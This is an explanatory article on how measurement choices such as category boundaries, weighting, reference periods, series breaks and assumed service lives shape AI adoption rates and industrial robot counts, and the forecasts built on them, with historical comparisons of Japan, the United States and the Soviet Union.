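# How definitions shape the statistics used to forecast the spread of AI

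## How an adoption statistic is built and turned into a forecast

Adoption statistics measure how far a technology has spread through a population. The basic quantity is the adoption rate, the share of a stated population that meets a stated test of using the technology, such as the share of farms that plant a new kind of seed or the share of firms that use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and researchers collect the data mostly through surveys, and sometimes from sales or subscription records. Forecasters then fit curves to the results to estimate how fast the technology is spreading and where the spread will stop. Whoever compiles the statistic has to choose both the population and the test, and with AI the choice makes a large difference to the adoption rate.

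*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board, compares three US survey estimates of AI adoption at the end of 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content) for their jobs, and 78 percent of the workforce had an employer that used AI of some kind. These estimates don't contradict each other, because each measures something different.

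### Ten firms, many rates

An invented economy of ten firms, with 1,000 employees between them, is enough to reproduce the spread.

| Firm | Employees | Use of AI | Latest use | Employees using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | Chatbot for paperwork in personnel and finance | This week | 350 |
| B | 200 | Machine-learning cameras that inspect parts on the production line | This week | 10 |
| C | 100 | None | – | 0 |
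| D | 40 | Chatbot for advertising copy | Two months ago | 4 |
| E | 20 | Accounting software with machine learning inside, unknown to the manager | This week | 3 |
| F, G, H, I | 15, 10, 8, 5 | None | – | 0 |
| J | 2 | Image generator for clients' designs | This week | 2 |

Suppose a statistician asks each manager whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. A, B and J answer yes, E does not know, and the other six answer no. The adoption rate is 30 percent.

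The category boundary is the rule that decides which machines, programs or activities count as the technology. If the question covers only generative AI, firm B drops out and the rate falls to 20 percent. If an engineer inspects everyone's software, firm E joins and the rate rises to 40 percent. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, counts E's situation among the field's main difficulties, since people may not know about AI inside a program they bought for some other purpose. In a 2021 survey, 23 percent of manufacturing plants used AI on a broad definition and 13 percent on a stricter one, according to *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the US Census Bureau's own work. The broad definition captures machinery that matters to production whether or not anyone calls it AI, while the narrow one is easier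 for respondents to recognise.

The next choice is how much use, and what kind, counts as adoption. If the survey asks only about AI used "in producing goods or services", firm A, whose chatbot handles paperwork, no longer qualifies, and the rate falls to 20 percent. (The Census Bureau made the reverse change in November 2025 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, or BTOS, which surveys firms every two weeks.) If the survey instead requires that at least a tenth of the staff use AI, A qualifies again but B does not, so the rate is still 20 percent, with a different pair of firms. Among US workers in November 2025, Allen reports, 40.7 percent used generative AI for work at all, 35.2 percent had used it in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it daily. Surveys also differ on whether trials count. In Goldschlag's chart of business AI use, the figure from the Census Bureau's 2019 Annual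 Business Survey excludes firms that were only testing AI, while the 2023 figure includes them, so part of any difference between the two comes from those firms.

The reference period is the time a survey question covers. Extending it from two weeks to six months adds firm D and raises the rate to 40 percent. The BTOS question covers two weeks, while the 2019 Annual Business Survey covered three years, 2016 to 2018. A short period suits a fast-changing technology because firms that adopted it last month show up as new, but it misses firms that use a chatbot only once a quarter.

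So far the unit of observation, the thing that counts as adopting, has been the firm. The 30 percent is a firm-weighted rate, in which every firm counts equally. If the statistician counts workers instead, 362 of the 1,000 knowingly used AI in the last two weeks, or 36 percent. The statistician can also keep the firm as the unit but weight each firm by its number of employees. Firms A, B and J employ 802 of the 1,000 workers, so this employment-weighted rate is 80 percent. The three rates, 30, 36 and 80 percent, fall in the same order as those from the three US surveys.

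Employment weighting usually raises AI adoption figures because large firms are more likely to adopt AI. Dinlersoz and colleagues cite a survey for 2017 in which fewer than 6 percent of firms used AI-related technologies, but those firms employed 18 percent of workers. Weighting can also lower the figure. If the question covers only generative AI used in producing goods or services, the two-person firm J is the only adopter, and the adoption rate falls from 10 percent to 0.2 percent when firms are weighted by employment.

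The rate also depends on the denominator. Excluding firm E because it answered "don't know" leaves three adopters out of nine, or 33 percent. Excluding firms with fewer than ten employees gives two out of seven, or 29 percent. Dinlersoz and colleagues explain that Census Bureau researchers exclude the "don't knows" in studies of the Annual Business Survey but keep them in studies of the BTOS. Allen puts them at 10 to 11 percent of BTOS respondents in late 2025. Excluding them would raise the BTOS adoption rate from 18 percent to about 20.

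The effects of these choices also compound. If the statistic counts any AI, including AI built into software, used in any function over six months, and weights firms by employment, the adoption rate for the ten firms is 86 percent. The narrowest combination above gave 0.2 percent for the same firms.

Most of these rates don't measure intensity, meaning how much or how often an adopter uses the technology. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, point out that the traditional measure counts a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. Firm A could go from one user to 350 and the firm-weighted rate would stay at 30 percent. They cite evidence that around 1910, differences in how intensively cotton mills used their spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity differences between countries. The yes-or-no measure remains in use partly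 because it is cheap to collect, and because it does show who has access.

### Stocks, flows and breaks

An adoption rate describes a stock, the number of units in use at a date. A flow is the number added during a period. If two more of the ten firms adopt AI next year and firm J stops using it, the gross flow is two, the net flow is one, and the stock goes from three to four.

Estimating the stock of machines in use from the flow of annual shipments requires an assumption about how long each machine lasts. Suppose manufacturers ship 100 machines every year. The stock settles at 1,000 if each machine lasts ten years and at 1,200 if each lasts twelve, so a statistician who has only shipment data can raise the estimate 20 percent by assuming the longer life. Shipments can also fall for years while the stock keeps rising, as long as more machines are shipped than retired.

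A series break is a jump in a statistic caused by a change in its definition or method. The best remedy is to run the new method alongside the old one for a while before rolling it out. *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection* (Smith et al., 2024) describes this as a parallel run. The difference between the two results is an estimate of the jump. *Measuring discontinuities* (2017), a paper from the Dutch statistical office, adds that most budgets are too small for a large enough parallel run. When the two methods never overlap, statisticians use time-series models to separate the real change from the effect of the redesign.

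A splice is a calculation that joins the series before and after a break. Suppose the old question gave 2 percent in year one and 10 percent in year five, when a new question gave 15 percent. A ratio splice multiplies every old figure by 15/10, which makes year one 3 percent. An additive splice adds the gap of 5 percentage points to every old figure, which makes year one 7 percent. Adoption therefore grew fivefold according to the ratio splice, but only slightly more than doubled according to the additive splice.

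The ratio splice is right if the old question missed the same proportion of adopters every year, and the additive splice is right if it undercounted adoption by the same number of percentage points every year. But an additive splice can show 5 percent adoption in a year when nobody had the technology, and a ratio splice can push a high old figure past 100 percent.

De la Fuente (2009), in *A Mixed Splicing Procedure for Economic Time Series*, compares the ratio splice, which he calls "retropolation", with interpolation, which treats the old series as correct at its start and assumes that the whole error arose afterwards. In the example, interpolation would keep year one at 2 percent and make growth seven and a half fold. In de la Fuente's Spanish case, a revision raised estimated employment in 2000 by 7.55 percent, and the national statistical office spread the correction over the five years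 since 1995. Output per worker then appeared to fall over those years, whereas the previous official series had shown a modest rise. Most of the discrepancy came from part-time jobs, and de la Fuente thought it implausible that surveyors had started to miss those only in 1995. His own splice assumed that 90 percent of the proportional error was already present in 1995, though he admitted that this value was not guaranteed to be correct.

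### The logistic curve

To get from a series to a forecast, researchers often fit a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - m)))

Here A(t) is adoption at time t, and exp is the exponential function. K is the saturation level, which the curve approaches as a ceiling. The midpoint m is the date at which adoption reaches half of K. The growth rate r sets the steepness of the curve. Adoption grows at a proportional rate of r(1 - A/K), which is close to r at the start, half of r at the midpoint, and close to zero near the ceiling. The net flow of new adopters peaks at the midpoint and then declines, although total adoption is still rising.

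In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted this S-shaped curve to the spread of hybrid seed corn across American states and crop reporting districts. It let him summarize large differences between areas with three numbers for each, which Griliches (1960) described as the date of beginning, the relative speed and the final level. Comin and Mestieri report that S-shaped curves have since fitted the spread of many technologies well, from drugs to manufacturing processes. One explanation is that people learn about a technology from those who already have it, so news of it travels slowly while adopters are few. Another is that firms differ in what adoption would cost or earn them, so they adopt at different times.

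The logistic curve fits well when adoption is measured as yes or no, however. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which draws on about 115 technologies in over 150 countries, reports that technologies do not follow this curve once the measure includes how intensively they are used. Whether the standard forecasting curve applies can therefore depend on what the statistician counts.

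The ceiling, K, is the hard parameter to estimate. If adoption is 5 percent in year zero and 10 percent in year two, a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100 percent gets a growth rate, r, of 0.37 and predicts 69 percent in year ten. One who assumes a ceiling of 40 percent gets an r of 0.42 and predicts 36 percent, although both curves fit the two data points exactly. The lower ceiling gives the higher growth rate, which is why *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) warns against comparing the steepness of curves with different ceilings.

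More data improves estimates of the curve, but only late in adoption. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) describes fits based only on the start of the curve as too uncertain to be of much use. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) tests this on home solar panels by progressively removing the latest months of data and refitting the curve each time. The estimates settled down only once the data extended past the peak in new installations. Fits to new installations were noisier than fits to the cumulative total but seemed to approach their final values sooner. Some forecasters avoid the problem by fixing the ceiling, K, in advance. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets it at the size of the whole car fleet, an assumption that is defensible for cars because one vehicle can replace another.

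### How a definition enters the forecast

Suppose a survey counts a constant fraction c of true adopters, so the reported rate is c × A(t). Growth from one year to the next is the ratio of c × A(t+1) to c × A(t), so c cancels. If c is one half, a rise in true adoption from 20 to 40 percent is reported as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. The reported levels are half the true ones, but the reported growth of 100 percent is correct. A logistic curve fitted to the reported figures has the correct growth rate r and midpoint m, but its ceiling is cK instead of K.

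This holds only if the forecaster estimates the ceiling from the data. If the forecaster fixes it at 100 percent, the true pair of figures gives an r of 0.98 and the reported pair gives 0.81, so an otherwise harmless undercount leads to a forecast of slower adoption.

An undercount distorts a forecast more when it shrinks over time. If true adoption stays at 20 percent for three years while the survey catches half of adopters in the first year, three quarters in the second and all of them in the third, the published rates will be 10, 15 and 20 percent. Adoption will seem to have doubled, and a curve fitted to those rates will extend a trend that came entirely from the survey. In general, the reported growth factor is the true growth factor multiplied by the growth factor of c, the share of adopters the survey catches.

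Even if the questionnaire stays the same, c can change, because respondents' understanding of what AI means can change as the technology evolves, as Goldschlag notes. If managers learn to spot the AI in their accounting software, c rises and measured growth exceeds true growth. If they come to think of an old system as ordinary software, c falls and the statistic misses some real growth. A constant gap in percentage points also distorts the growth rate. If the survey misses 5 points each year, a true rise from 20 to 40 percent appears as a rise from 15 to 35, which is growth of 133 percent instead of 100.

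Definitions also change the true ceiling. The share of firms in which anybody uses AI could plausibly approach 100 percent, while the share of workers who use it every day may level off well below that. The ceiling also depends on the denominator. The textbook measure in Comin and Mestieri divides adopters by a fixed number of potential adopters, and someone has to decide who those are. In a BTOS supplement from the winter of 2023–24, 81 percent of the businesses that did not expect to use AI within six months said the reason was that it was not applicable to them. A forecaster who accepted that answer would set the ceiling, K, far below 100 percent. Dinlersoz and colleagues suggest that this obstacle may recede as the tools improve and businesses learn of uses for them, in which case that ceiling would be too low.

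A survey of generative AI and a survey of all AI measure different things, so the first isn't wrong to leave out firm B's cameras. But a survey of all AI that misses firm E's software is wrong by its own definition. A sound figure can also be mislabeled. Goldschlag's chart of the "percent of businesses using AI" includes the 78 percent from the survey of executives, which by Allen's account is employment-weighted. Counting every firm equally gives 69.4 percent in the same sample, in which large firms are heavily over-represented. The 78 percent is a reasonable estimate of the share of American workers whose firm uses AI, but it is far too high as an estimate of the share of American firms that use it.

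## Industrial robots in Japan and the United States in the 1980s

An industrial robot is, roughly, a mechanical arm that does factory work such as welding, painting or loading other machines. American engineers built the first one in 1961, and Kawasaki Heavy Industries began making robots in Japan in 1969 under an American licence. By 1980 Japan was well ahead, and officials in Washington wanted to know by how much. This was hard to measure because the two countries defined industrial robots differently.

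### Six Japanese classes and one American definition

The Japan Industrial Robot Association (JIRA) sorted robots by how they receive their instructions. In a background paper for the Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), Paul Aron of the brokerage Daiwa Securities America described JIRA's six classes and estimated how many machines in each were in use.

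| Class | How it works | In use in Japan, end of 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual manipulator | An operator controls it directly | 8,790 |
| Fixed-sequence robot | Repeats a series of steps that is hard to change | 56,460 |
| Variable-sequence robot | Repeats a series of steps that is easy to change | 6,100 |
| Playback robot | Records movements under human guidance, then repeats them | 3,460, including numerically controlled robots |
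| Numerically controlled robot | Follows numerical data from tapes, cards or switches | Included above |
| Intelligent robot | Senses changes in its surroundings and adjusts to them | 1,690 |
| All six classes | | 76,500 |

American industry used a narrower definition. According to Hogge and Cutchin (1983), in *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets*, a report for the US International Trade Commission, it defined a robot as a "reprogrammable, multifunctional manipulator" that can do a variety of tasks. This definition excludes manual manipulators, which have no program, and fixed-sequence machines, which are hard to reprogram. Without those two classes, Japan's count falls from 76,500 robots to 11,250.

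Aron put the American stock at 4,370. Japan had 17.5 times as many robots as the United States by the Japanese definition and 2.6 times as many by the American one. Aron also used a third category, "sophisticated robots", which also excludes variable-sequence machines. Japan had 5,150 of those, 1.2 times the American total, although that comparison understates Japan's lead unless the simplest American machines are excluded too.

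Most of the gap between 76,500 and 11,250 depends on the word "easily" in JIRA's definitions. Fixed-sequence and variable-sequence robots both repeat a series of steps, and the definitions differ only in whether someone can easily change those steps. Nearly three quarters of Japan's robots were fixed-sequence.

There is a reasonable case for counting simpler machines as robots. A Japanese law of 1971 described an industrial robot as an all-purpose machine with a memory that replaces human labour by moving automatically. A fixed-sequence machine does replace a worker, though a manual manipulator fits the law badly because a person has to work it. Aron thought that Japanese firms had learned robotics gradually, starting with unsophisticated manipulators and adding more complex controls, while American and European producers often concentrated on the most expensive machines. A count that starts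 with programmable robots misses the early part of that process.

Japan's wide definition of a robot also benefited Japanese companies financially. The government let buyers of robots write off an extra 13 percent of the price in the first year, and Hogge and Cutchin point out that the definition extended this tax break to a wide range of mechanical devices.

The wide count also distorts comparisons between countries, which is a worse defect. American factories had many machines built to repeat one task, which engineers called "hard automation", but the American robot total excluded them. Hogge and Cutchin mention that aircraft plants already had a large amount of it. The ratio of 17.5 therefore compares Japan's robots and much of its simpler automation with America's robots alone. A fair comparison using the Japanese definition would have required counting the equivalent American machines.

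The definition of a robot affects measured growth as well as the number counted. Aron forecast that Japanese output across all six classes would rise from 19,700 machines in 1980 to 67,900 in 1985, a 3.4-fold increase. Output in the four classes that Americans recognised would rise tenfold, from 3,200 to nearly 32,000. Aron expected buyers to move towards programmable machines, and Hogge and Cutchin believed that up to 80 percent of Japan's shipments in 1982 already met the American definition, unlike those of earlier years. When a factory replaces a fixed-sequence machine with an intelligent robot, its robot count rises from zero to one under the American definition but stays at one under the Japanese definition.

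### Two narrow counts that disagree

Studies that used the same narrow definition did not always produce the same figures. *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (Tani, 1987) also excluded manual and fixed-sequence machines from the Japanese data, and Tani criticised two earlier researchers for not adjusting enough. Tani's results match those of Hogge and Cutchin almost exactly for 1980 and 1982, but not for 1978.

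| Robots in use | 1978 | 1980 | 1982 | Growth, 1978–82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Hogge and Cutchin | 10,095 | 14,246 | 31,900 | 3.2-fold |
| Japan, Tani | 6,500 | 14,250 | 31,857 | 4.9-fold |
| United States, Hogge and Cutchin | 2,831 | 3,849 | 7,232 | 2.6-fold |
| United States, Tani | 2,500 | 3,400 | 6,250 | 2.5-fold |

The most likely reason the estimates for 1979 differ is that, according to Aron, JIRA had not previously separated fixed-sequence from variable-sequence robots, so anyone who wanted a narrow count for the late 1970s had to guess the split. For the end of 1979, Aron chose a conservative estimate of 4,300 variable-sequence robots over a higher one of 10,250. The lower estimate gives Japan a total of about 8,000 robots by the American definition, and the higher one gives about 14,000. The other two sources' figures for 1979, 11,533 and 9,100, fall between these totals.

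The disagreement over 1978 had a large effect on measured growth, even though it had disappeared by 1982. Japan's stock grew by 33 percent a year between 1978 and 1982 according to Hogge and Cutchin's figures, and by 49 percent a year according to Tani's. A forecaster in 1982 who extended each trend by three years would have predicted about 76,000 robots in 1985 from the first series and 105,000 from the second. Tani's figure for 1985 is 93,000.

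The two series also differ on how much Japan's lead grew. In Hogge and Cutchin's series, Japan had 3.6 times as many robots as the United States in 1978 and 4.4 times as many in 1982. In Tani's, the ratio nearly doubled, from 2.6 to 5.1.

Japan is ahead of the United States in every one of these counts, so its lead is hard to doubt, but the size of that lead is less certain. Even the three narrow estimates for 1980 differ, giving Japan 2.6, 3.7 or 4.2 times as many robots.

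Japan's lead is larger when robots are counted relative to the workforce. Tani's figures for 1985 give a robot density (robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees) of 75 in Japan and 10 in the United States. Japan's density was 7.3 times that of the United States, but its stock of robots was 4.7 times as large, because the United States had many more manufacturing workers. Using density also changes which country ranks first in earlier years. Sweden was ahead of Japan until 1980, though Tani warns that one company's purchases could move the national figure in so small a country.

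At least one robot density figure from the period is unusable. Hogge and Cutchin repeat a figure from a government telegram that gave Japan one robot per 4,000 workers. At that ratio, their own count of 31,900 robots would imply about 128 million workers, more than Japan's entire population at the time.

### How many years behind?

Tani wanted to express each country's position as a number of years behind Japan. On a logarithmic scale, the density curves of the main industrial countries rose at similar slopes, so it seemed that one curve might describe them all if each country started at a different date. Tani fitted this equation to 51 observations from six countries between 1974 and 1985:

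log10(D) = A + b + a × t

D is the number of robots per thousand manufacturing employees, and t is the number of years since 1980. The slope a is the same for every country. The term b is zero for Japan and has a separate value for each other country, which shifts that country's line down.

The estimate of a was 0.1675, which means that density grew by 47 percent a year (10^0.1675 = 1.47). For the United States, b was -0.7285, which means that American density was on average 19 percent of Japan's in the same year. Tani divided 0.7285 by 0.1675 to express this gap in years, which put the United States 4.3 years behind Japan. The same calculation put West Germany 4.9 years behind, Italy 5.8, France 6.3 and Britain 7.5.

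The lag depends on which Japanese machines are included in D. The main table in Tani's paper gives 93,000 robots for Japan in 1985, but an appendix gives 65,513. The lower figure covers only playback, numerically controlled and intelligent robots, and excludes variable-sequence machines. It approximates the stock by adding up domestic shipments from 1978 to 1985, so it omits machines installed before 1978 and still counts later ones that had been scrapped.

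The smaller figure is 70 percent of the larger one. If that proportion held in every year, each Japanese value of log10(D) would fall by 0.152, and the American lag would shrink by 0.9 years (0.152 / 0.1675), to 3.4 years. The growth rate would stay at 47 percent. The standard error on the American coefficient corresponds to only about 0.4 years. The statistical margin in Tani's table therefore understates the real uncertainty, because it does not account for the choice of definition.

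The true effect could be smaller or larger than 0.9 years. A fair comparison would also exclude the simplest American robots. Tani notes that American shipments of robots without servo control, probably the nearest equivalent to variable-sequence machines, were less than a fifth of shipments with it. Excluding that many would add up to half a year back to the lag. The share of variable-sequence machines in Japan's narrow count was also almost certainly not constant. In Aron's estimates for 1980, they make up more than half of that count, and the same calculation then gives a correction of 2.0 years. If those estimates are right, Japan's more advanced robots were multiplying faster than the narrow total, and no single lag describes the whole period.

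The assumption that robot density grew at the same rate in both countries is a bigger weakness than the definition. In 1974, Japan had 0.083 robots per thousand employees and the United States had 0.059, which put the United States 0.9 years behind at a growth rate of 47 percent a year. By 1985 it was 5.1 years behind. Tani noticed that American growth had been slow in the late 1970s but thought it had since returned to the usual rate. The 4.3-year figure is an average over a period in which the United States was falling further behind.

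Tani suggested that the leading country's curve could help predict the others. Later figures allow a rough test of this. JPRS's *Industrial Robotics* (1991), a US government translation of Soviet research, cites a French robotics federation's estimate of 210,000 robots in Japan and 38,000 in the United States at the end of 1989. If the United States had still been 4.3 years behind Japan, it would have had about 130,000 robots by then, assuming manufacturing employment stayed at its 1985 level. On the same assumption, its 38,000 robots gave it the density Japan had reached in 1981, so the lag had grown to about eight years.

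According to the Soviet survey, these counts use definitions that differ by country, but no plausible change of definition explains a forecast more than three times too high. Japan's growth had also slowed, from Tani's 47 percent a year to about 23 percent between 1985 and 1989. Tani's equation assumed constant growth and no saturation level, so it could not have predicted the slowdown, whichever machines Tani had counted.

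### The forecast of 22,000 American robots

In 1983, American producers told the Trade Commission that they expected US output to rise from 3,400 robots in 1984 to 22,000 in 1988, or about 59 percent a year. According to Hogge and Cutchin, output had grown by 30 percent in 1982, and producers expected 25 percent for 1983. The producers had a stake in the forecast, because they had built capacity for 6,827 robots a year and were using less than half of it.

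Some of the growth in American robot output came from a new product, educational robots, which were simple devices for teaching students and engineers. They often sold for under $3,500, while the average robot shipped within the United States cost about $50,000. An educational robot can satisfy the American definition because it is a manipulator that its owner can reprogram for different tasks, but it doesn't weld or assemble anything for sale. Output grew by 30 percent in 1982 with these devices included and by 16 percent without them. Hogge and Cutchin warned that the forecast for 1988 included an increasing number of them.

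Census Bureau data in Tani's appendix show that American manufacturers shipped 12,330 complete robots in 1984 and 1985 together, and that 43 percent were educational, hobby, experimental or similar machines. That leaves about 7,000 robots for industry. Steady growth from 3,400 robots in 1984 to the forecast of 22,000 in 1988 would have required about 8,800 in those two years. Total shipments were therefore 40 percent above the forecast path, while shipments of industrial robots alone were 20 percent below it. The industrial comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, since the forecast included some educational robots, but it was the better warning of what came next.

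The U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* reports that the value of American robot shipments fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to less than $150.6 million in 1989. At the average price in 1983, the 1989 sum would buy about 3,000 robots. New orders in the third quarter of 1989 were 672 units, or about 2,700 a year. Both annual figures are roughly a seventh of the 22,000 robots forecast for 1988. To sell 22,000 robots on 1989 revenue, producers would have had to charge less than $7,000 each on average, which is closer to the price of a classroom model than a welding robot.

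Westinghouse and Cincinnati Milacron had left the robot business by then, and imports supplied at least 62.7 percent of the market. The Commerce Department blamed low demand from American factories and over-complicated early products, among other things. Sales were slow to recover, even with imports included. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000) reports a record of 12,500 robots for the whole US market in 1997.

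Aron's forecasts for Japan, which he called "guesstimates", did much better. He expected Japan to make 57,450 robots by the American definition in 1990, and *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* reports that Japanese factories installed over 60,000 that year. The comparison is inexact because production differs from installations, and because Japan's figures in the international statistics included some simpler machines until a series break around 2000. Unlike the producers' total of 22,000, Aron's forecasts covered each class separately, so readers could see how much of the expected growth came from machines that met the American definition.

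Forecasts of how many workers robots would displace also fell. The Soviet survey in JPRS cites an early estimate from Carnegie Mellon University that robots would free 7 million American workers from production. A forecast from the second half of the decade, by the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin, put the number at 2 million or more by 2000. The survey attributes the lower expectations mainly to the difficulty of putting robots to work in factories.

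### The Soviet count

In December 1980, *Time* magazine reported that the Soviet Union had 25 robots. Aron thought Americans had taken undue comfort from this, and estimated that Soviet factories had produced between 2,000 and 3,000 that year. American factories produced 1,269. This put the United States third in the world by units produced, behind Japan and the Soviet Union, although Aron added that Soviet factories tended to make less sophisticated machines.

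The Soviet plan for 1986 to 1990 called for 100,000 robots. According to the survey in JPRS, which two Moscow engineers wrote in 1990, about 69 percent of the robots in Soviet industry had cyclic control, meaning they repeated a simple sequence. Another 28 percent could move to programmed positions. Only 3 percent had microprocessors that controlled the whole path of the arm, compared with 31 percent of robots in the West and Japan.

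If those proportions applied to the planned output, whether the Soviet Union had more robots than the United States depended on which machines were counted. All 100,000 machines would be well over twice the American stock of 38,000 in 1989. Excluding the cyclic machines reduces the Soviet total to 31,000, which puts the United States ahead. If only robots with full path control count, the Soviet Union has about 3,000 and the United States nearly 12,000, assuming that the Western average held in the United States. These comparisons favor the Soviet Union because they use a production target instead of a count of working machines. The engineers reported that Soviet robots typically ran for about 2,000 hours between failures, compared with 10,000 for Western ones.

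bne IntelliNews' *Russia's robot industry struggles* cites estimates that the Soviet Union had produced as many as 100,000 robots by the early 1990s, which is suspiciously close to the planned figure. The Robot Report gives the International Federation of Robotics' count for Russia at the end of 2010 as only 1,058. Much of the difference must come from scrapping, since even a robot built in 1990 would have been twenty years old by then. Russia was also only one of the states that inherited Soviet factories. A stricter definition may explain some of the rest, but a count made two decades later is poor evidence of how many Soviet machines would have met the American definition when they were new.

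## The international robot count and China's fall in the rankings

The count of 1,058 Russian robots came from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association, which publishes yearly figures for most industrial countries under a single definition. A United Nations commission began compiling these figures in 1973, and the IFR took over between 2003 and 2005, according to *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021). The shared definition solved much of the problem Aron and Tani had in comparing Japan with the United States. But the IFR also publishes robots per worker, and the definition did not cover how workers were counted. For China, the IFR used a workforce figure that was about a third of the real one. When it switched to better employment data in April 2026, China fell from third to 22nd in robots per worker, although it had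 more robots than ever.

### What the IFR counts

The IFR gets its data from the companies that sell robots. According to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), nearly all suppliers report their installations by country, industry and application, and national associations fill in for those that don't report directly. Robot makers know what they sold, so this method doesn't depend on managers who don't know what technology they own. But it misses robots that companies build for their own factories. It also puts some robots in the wrong country or year, because many suppliers report shipments, and a dealer may export a robot or keep it in storage.

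The definition comes from standard 8373 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which describes an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes. "Reprogrammable" means someone can change the robot's movements without physically altering it, and "multipurpose" means someone can adapt it to a different application, with physical changes if necessary. This definition is close to the American one of the 1980s and excludes manual manipulators and most of the fixed-sequence machines that once dominated Japan's total.

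The IFR also excludes "dedicated" robots, which are designed for a particular machine and controlled by it. Examples are loaders for machine tools and equipment that places parts on circuit boards. It does count robots that move silicon wafers, because they have their own control systems. Two arms could therefore do much the same job, but the statistics would include only the one with its own controller.

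There is a practical case for this rule. A dedicated loader is effectively a component of another machine, and counting it would make it hard to explain why other moving components are left out. The IFR also compiles its figures mainly for robot companies, which want to know the size of their market. The exclusion is harder to defend when an economist wants to know how much work machines have taken over. In the journal version of their survey, Jurkat and colleagues (2022) recommend treating the count as a proxy for automation in general, since it covers only one kind.

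### Mobile robots, service robots and humanoids

The IFR classifies a wheeled robot that carries parts around a factory as a service robot, not an industrial robot, because it usually has fewer than three axes and can't manipulate anything. If the vehicle carries a robot arm, the arm counts as an industrial robot and the vehicle as a service robot, so one machine appears in both sets of statistics.

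An industrial robot arm that mixes drinks in a bar appears in both the industrial and service robot counts. The IFR's suppliers decided to keep such arms in the industrial count wherever they are used. Starting with the 2024 data, the IFR has recorded service and medical uses separately so that people using the data can exclude them.

The boundary between industrial and service robots affects measured growth as well as totals. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. Sales of professional service robots, which exclude household devices such as robot vacuum cleaners, rose 24 percent to almost 250,000 (IFR, 2026). Adding the two gives about 850,000 robots and growth of nearly 15 percent. That total counts some machines twice, and many of the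 service robots work outside factories. But 117,000 of the service robots were for transport and logistics, and a measure of factory automation could reasonably include some of those.

For now, humanoid robots have their own category and definition. In March 2026 the IFR (2026) was running separate surveys of industrial, service and humanoid robots. A humanoid that moves boxes in a car plant has programmable arms and travels under its own control, so the rule for vehicles with arms would seem to put it in both of the older categories. A separate survey avoids that and keeps a new product with uncertain prospects from disturbing a long series. But if factories started buying humanoids in place of fixed arms, and the IFR counted them only in the new survey, the industrial series would show a slowdown in automation that hadn't happened.

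### The break in Japan's figures

Before 2001, Japan's figures included dedicated robots as well as multipurpose ones. The Japanese association then adopted the international definition, which created a series break between 2000 and 2001.

The break removed dedicated robots from the count of new installations immediately, but according to Jurkat and colleagues the stock still included old ones until they reached the end of their assumed lives. Suppose Japanese factories installed 50,000 machines every year, of which 10,000 were dedicated, and each machine lasted 12 years. The stock would be 600,000. After the change, recorded installations would drop by 20 percent in one year, while the recorded stock would shrink by 10,000 a year for 12 years, until it reached 480,000. On a chart, the sudden drop in installations would look like a break in the data, but the gradual fall in the stock would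 look like a long decline in Japanese automation.

Jurkat and colleagues think Japan's figures have been more comparable with other countries' since 2010 at the latest. A trend fitted to the Japanese stock between 2000 and 2010 partly reflects the disappearance of machines that the association had stopped counting.

### How long a robot lasts

For every country except Japan, the IFR estimates the stock of working robots by adding up installations over the last 12 years, so a robot installed in 2013 still counts in full at the end of 2024 but is dropped a year later. Japan's association calculates its own stock. Nobody counts the robots still working in the world's factories, and Müller considers a full count infeasible for the foreseeable future.

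The evidence for a 12-year service life is thin. A pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested that the average was closer to 15 years. Tax rules in Germany and the United States let firms write off many robots over five or six years, but firms can keep using them afterward, so these periods probably understate how long robots last. However, Müller expects the cheap robots of recent years to last less than five years.

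To see how much the assumption matters, take two countries that each installed 100,000 robots last year. The first has installed the same number every year, and the second has increased its installations by 10 percent a year.

| Assumed service life | Stock with constant installations | Stock with installations growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 500,000 | 417,000 |
| 12 years | 1,200,000 | 750,000 |
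| 15 years | 1,500,000 | 837,000 |

Raising the assumed life of a robot from 12 years to 15 adds 25 percent to the first country's stock but only 12 percent to the second's, because the second installed relatively few robots 13 to 15 years ago. The first country has 1.2 times as many robots as the second if they last five years and 1.8 times as many if they last 15. A longer assumed life therefore favours countries that automated early, such as Japan, over newcomers such as China.

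The stock's growth rate is less sensitive to the assumed service life. The second country's stock grows by 10 percent a year whichever life the statistician assumes, as long as its installations keep growing steadily. But changes in actual service lives will distort the growth estimate if the assumption stays at 12 years. For example, if cheap, short-lived robots make up a rising share of sales, the estimated stock will include more and more robots that their owners have already scrapped, and it will grow faster than the real one.

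Economists usually assume that equipment loses a fixed percentage of its value each year, so Jurkat and colleagues worked out what percentage the IFR's method implies. They used this formula:

δ = 1 - (R(t) - I(t)) / R(t-1)

R is the stock at the end of a year, I is the number of robots installed during the year, and δ is the share of the previous year's stock that disappears. Between 1993 and 2019, δ averaged 4 percent a year for individual countries and 7 percent for the world.

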